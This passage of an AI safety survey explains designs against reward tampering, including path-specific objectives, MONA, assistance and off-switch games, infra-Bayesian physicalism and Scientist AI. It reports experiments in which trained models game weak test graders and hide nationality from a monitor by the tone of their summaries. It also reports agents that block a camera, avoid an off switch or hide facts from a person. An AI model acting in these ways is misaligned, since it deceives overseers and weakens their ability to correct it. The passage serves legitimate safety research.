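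The assistant can't learn that model from ratings alone, because it never observes the wishes behind them, so the designer has to specify how ratings relate to wishes. The envelope construction avoids this, but it needs a reliable estimate of what would have happened under a harmless default behaviour. It may also ignore a genuine correction if the householder would not have made it under the default. Neither version prevents the assistant from seeking information forcefully, such as by interrogating her about soup.

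Armstrong and colleagues also note that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Preventing rigging therefore limits later correction, and the designer has to settle a great deal in advance. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a compromise in which the agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but is indifferent to people replacing that process.

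### Withholding credit for some effects

The householder's mood is a harder case than the log, because a designer can't easily say what her mood ought to be. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action. Suppose a compliment raises the householder's average rating of dinner from 4.0 to 4.4. With her mood as the delicate part and silence as the default, the assistant scores the dinner at 4.0 whether or not it compliments her, so it has no reason to flatter her.

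They illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, but an agent that must score its plans as if the person were still standing there takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, this second agent takes the short path, since it can respond to changes in the delicate state (here, the person's position) that it had no reason to cause.

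This protects people only if accidental influence on the delicate state is mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users came to like whatever topics it showed them. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing users the same topics repeatedly.

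Several other designs are versions of this method. Current-reward-function optimisation, for example, treats the reward program as delicate and holds it at its present value. All of them need a causal model that includes every important route through the delicate part. An assistant whose model omits the effect of compliments on mood would credit the extra 0.4 to whatever it did that evening, perhaps including the compliment. When there is more than one step, experiments alone can't determine the quantity the method requires, so the designer also needs a simulation or further assumptions.

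### Rewarding each step before its results are known

A designer who can't list the delicate parts of the world could make the system's training short-sighted. *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, or MONA, does this. An ordinary learner chooses each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA learner chooses for

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only from the overseer's foresight. The householder might approve of soaking the beans overnight because she can see why it helps. An obscure sequence of steps that ended with a 5 in the log would earn nothing for its early steps.

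*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal influence diagram to prove that such an agent has no incentive to control states or rewards beyond the current step. The paper then compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The graders checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the experimenters had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code. The experimenters had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they suspect this affected what it learned.

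In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. The experimenters set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical figures. A monitor that read everything it wrote hardly ever objected. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

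The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera that ended the task once it detected one box going into the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and earned reward for both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the summaries' tone. A less serious problem is that an overseer who forecasts poorly will approve some useless steps. In the camera task, even quite noisy approval could produce good behaviour if the agent planned a few steps ahead.

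MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. And it misses good plans that no overseer would understand in time, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first mistook for a blunder. MONA's designers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because those systems were still too weak, and the stakes of their uses too low, for cheating to do much harm.

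The MONA paper also acknowledges a limit that applies to incentive-based designs more widely. MONA removes the reward for multi-step cheating from training, but a trained network might still cheat if it has picked up goals that training didn't directly encourage. A proof about an objective therefore gives little assurance about such a network. A system that couldn't represent the log at all would be safe from this particular danger, if someone could build one that remained unable to represent it.

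### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share a payoff, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what she does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a formal version in 2016, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

The safeguard is the assistant's uncertainty. While the assistant is unsure whether a plan is good for the householder, it gains by letting her veto the plan (section 6). It therefore has an incentive to let her keep the off switch, at least until it becomes certain, rightly or wrongly, of what she would say.

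This argument assumes that the householder knows everything relevant. Suppose instead that the assistant has made a stew, and only the assistant knows whether it contains nuts. Only the householder knows whether her guest loves nuts or is allergic to them. All four combinations are equally likely, and stopping the stew is worth 0.

| Value of serving | Guest loves nuts | Guest is allergic |
|---|---|---|
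| Stew with nuts | 5 | -5 |
| Stew without nuts | -1 | 3 |

If the assistant always asks and she can answer only "serve" or "stop", her best policy is to serve the stew to a guest who loves nuts and stop it for one who is allergic. The average payoff is (5 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 1. They do better if the assistant serves the nut-free stew without asking and asks only about the one with nuts. The average payoff is then (5 + 0 − 1 + 3)/4, or 1.75. In half the cases where the assistant doesn't ask, she would have stopped the stew if she had known what was in it.

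*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a 2024 paper by Andrew Garber and colleagues, shows more generally that even when the human is perfectly rational and the machine has exactly the same objective, the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid her off switch. If the assistant could tell her about the nuts, the average payoff would rise to 2 and she could keep her veto. But Garber and colleagues found that a limited ability to communicate can also make the machine defer less.

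An assistant may even have a reason to keep the householder ignorant. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) that one cause is the noisily rational model of people from section 6. Suppose onion soup is better for her than tomato by 6 units when the onions are fresh and by 2 when they are old, which are equally likely. With β equal to 1, the model predicts that she chooses onion 99.8% of the time when she knows the onions are fresh and 88.1% when she knows they are old. Her average gain over always having tomato is then 3.87. If she doesn't know their age, onion has an average advantage of 4 and she chooses it 98.2% of the time, for a gain of 3.93, so the assistant should hide the onions' age.

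That conclusion assumes that her occasional choice of tomato is a random slip. If old onions upset her stomach, the assistant has hidden the fact she needed. A wrong model of the person can therefore lead a machine that shares her goal to deceive her for her own good. The same paper found that interference can be optimal even when the human plays optimally, so a better model of her would not always prevent it.

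### A model class made of physical worlds

Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) requires physical models rather than excluding them. Every hypothesis must describe a physical world and include beliefs about what various computations output. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations that world is running. The agent finds itself by looking for its own program among them. Its preferences are about which computations run, so it doesn't need a reward signal.

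Such an agent has no Cartesian boundary (section 3). It can represent the possibility that a falling pan will destroy its processor, or that an update will change its decisions. Kosoy also intends the approach to weaken the malign hypotheses of section 5. A hypothesis for a Solomonoff learner has to output the learner's data, and simulators gain influence by controlling that output. A physicalist hypothesis describes a world from the outside and has no such output for them to control.

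The "infra-Bayesian" part addresses misspecification. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. The agent can therefore hold a partial theory, such as one that describes how soup behaves but places no constraints on the weather. The truth only has to lie in one of these sets, which is much less demanding than requiring a single distribution to be exactly right.

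The mathematics of this approach requires that the agent never count running an extra computation as bad in itself. The agent could value happy lives, but it could not directly object to a simulation of somebody suffering, which is a serious limitation for anyone worried about mindcrime. The approach is also a theory of ideal agents, and turning it into a practical program is a separate problem.

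In 2022, Kosoy proposed that a value-learning agent look for its *precursors*, agents that could have prevented it from being created, and infer what they want from the programs they run. This doesn't depend on a rating button, so a faulty panel would do little harm. But the agent could pick the wrong precursor or misread the right one, and it would then serve the wrong goals with no rating to correct it.

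### Limiting the subject matter

Evan Hubinger's 2020 survey *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* includes *STEM AI*, a design in which developers would train a system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use tools to inspect its internal workings and check that it wasn't modeling anything outside its sandbox. The design applies the argument for avoiding human models (section 4) and adds a way to enforce that restriction.

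The feedback can come from an automatic checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, so the system has no rater to flatter. If the checker has a bug, the system will learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. A false proof does fairly limited harm, but a simulator that miscalculates a bridge's strength could lead people to build a dangerous one. Such a system also couldn't work as a household assistant.

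### Scientist AI

*Scientist AI* limits the system's purpose but lets it reason about any subject. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system with two parts. A world model generates causal theories and gives more weight to those that are shorter and explain the data better. An inference machine then uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question.

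The Scientist AI design is based on the argument that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it can act only by stating probabilities and is meant to have no goals. It carries no memory from one question to the next. Training compares its estimates with the probabilities that its own theories imply, so it is never rewarded for what happens in the outside world.

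The system can model people, deception and reward tampering in as much detail as the evidence supports. It records as a fact that somebody wrote a sentence, and treats the sentence's truth as one possible cause of their writing it. If asked whether the householder enjoyed her soup, it would weigh several explanations for the 5 in the log, including pleasure, politeness and a network fault.

One proposal is to use a system that averages over several theories as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI systems. Suppose three theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they estimate an action's chance of causing harm at 1%, 1% and 50% respectively. The weighted average is 5.9%, so a guardrail with a limit of 2% would block the action. A guardrail that used only the theory with the most weight would estimate the risk at 1% and allow it.

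A prediction can change what it predicts. To avoid this, users could ask what would happen if nobody ever read the answer. But if the system's theories give that assumption zero probability, the probability it has to calculate is zero divided by zero, and training doesn't determine what it outputs. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden goal could then influence the answer. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to block harmful questions and answers.

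Their case against malign theories is less convincing. They argue that ten extra bits of hidden agenda would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. In Christiano's argument (section 5), however, the agenda belongs to the inhabitants of a simulated universe, so nobody has to add it to an honest theory. They also argue that a limited computing budget penalises theories that use computation on scheming, which addresses Christiano's argument more directly. They say this threat needs more research.

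When Bengio and his colleagues published the proposal in February 2025, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those of the leading AI companies. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that June to develop the idea.

A further weakness is that training can miss theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping every mountain in the world using only an altimeter, since nobody could be sure of having found them all. They suggest starting the system with all existing scientific theories, but those don't cover the householder's panel. If training never finds the theory that her network garbles ratings on Tuesdays, the system will misread the low numbers just as it would if a designer had deliberately excluded that theory.
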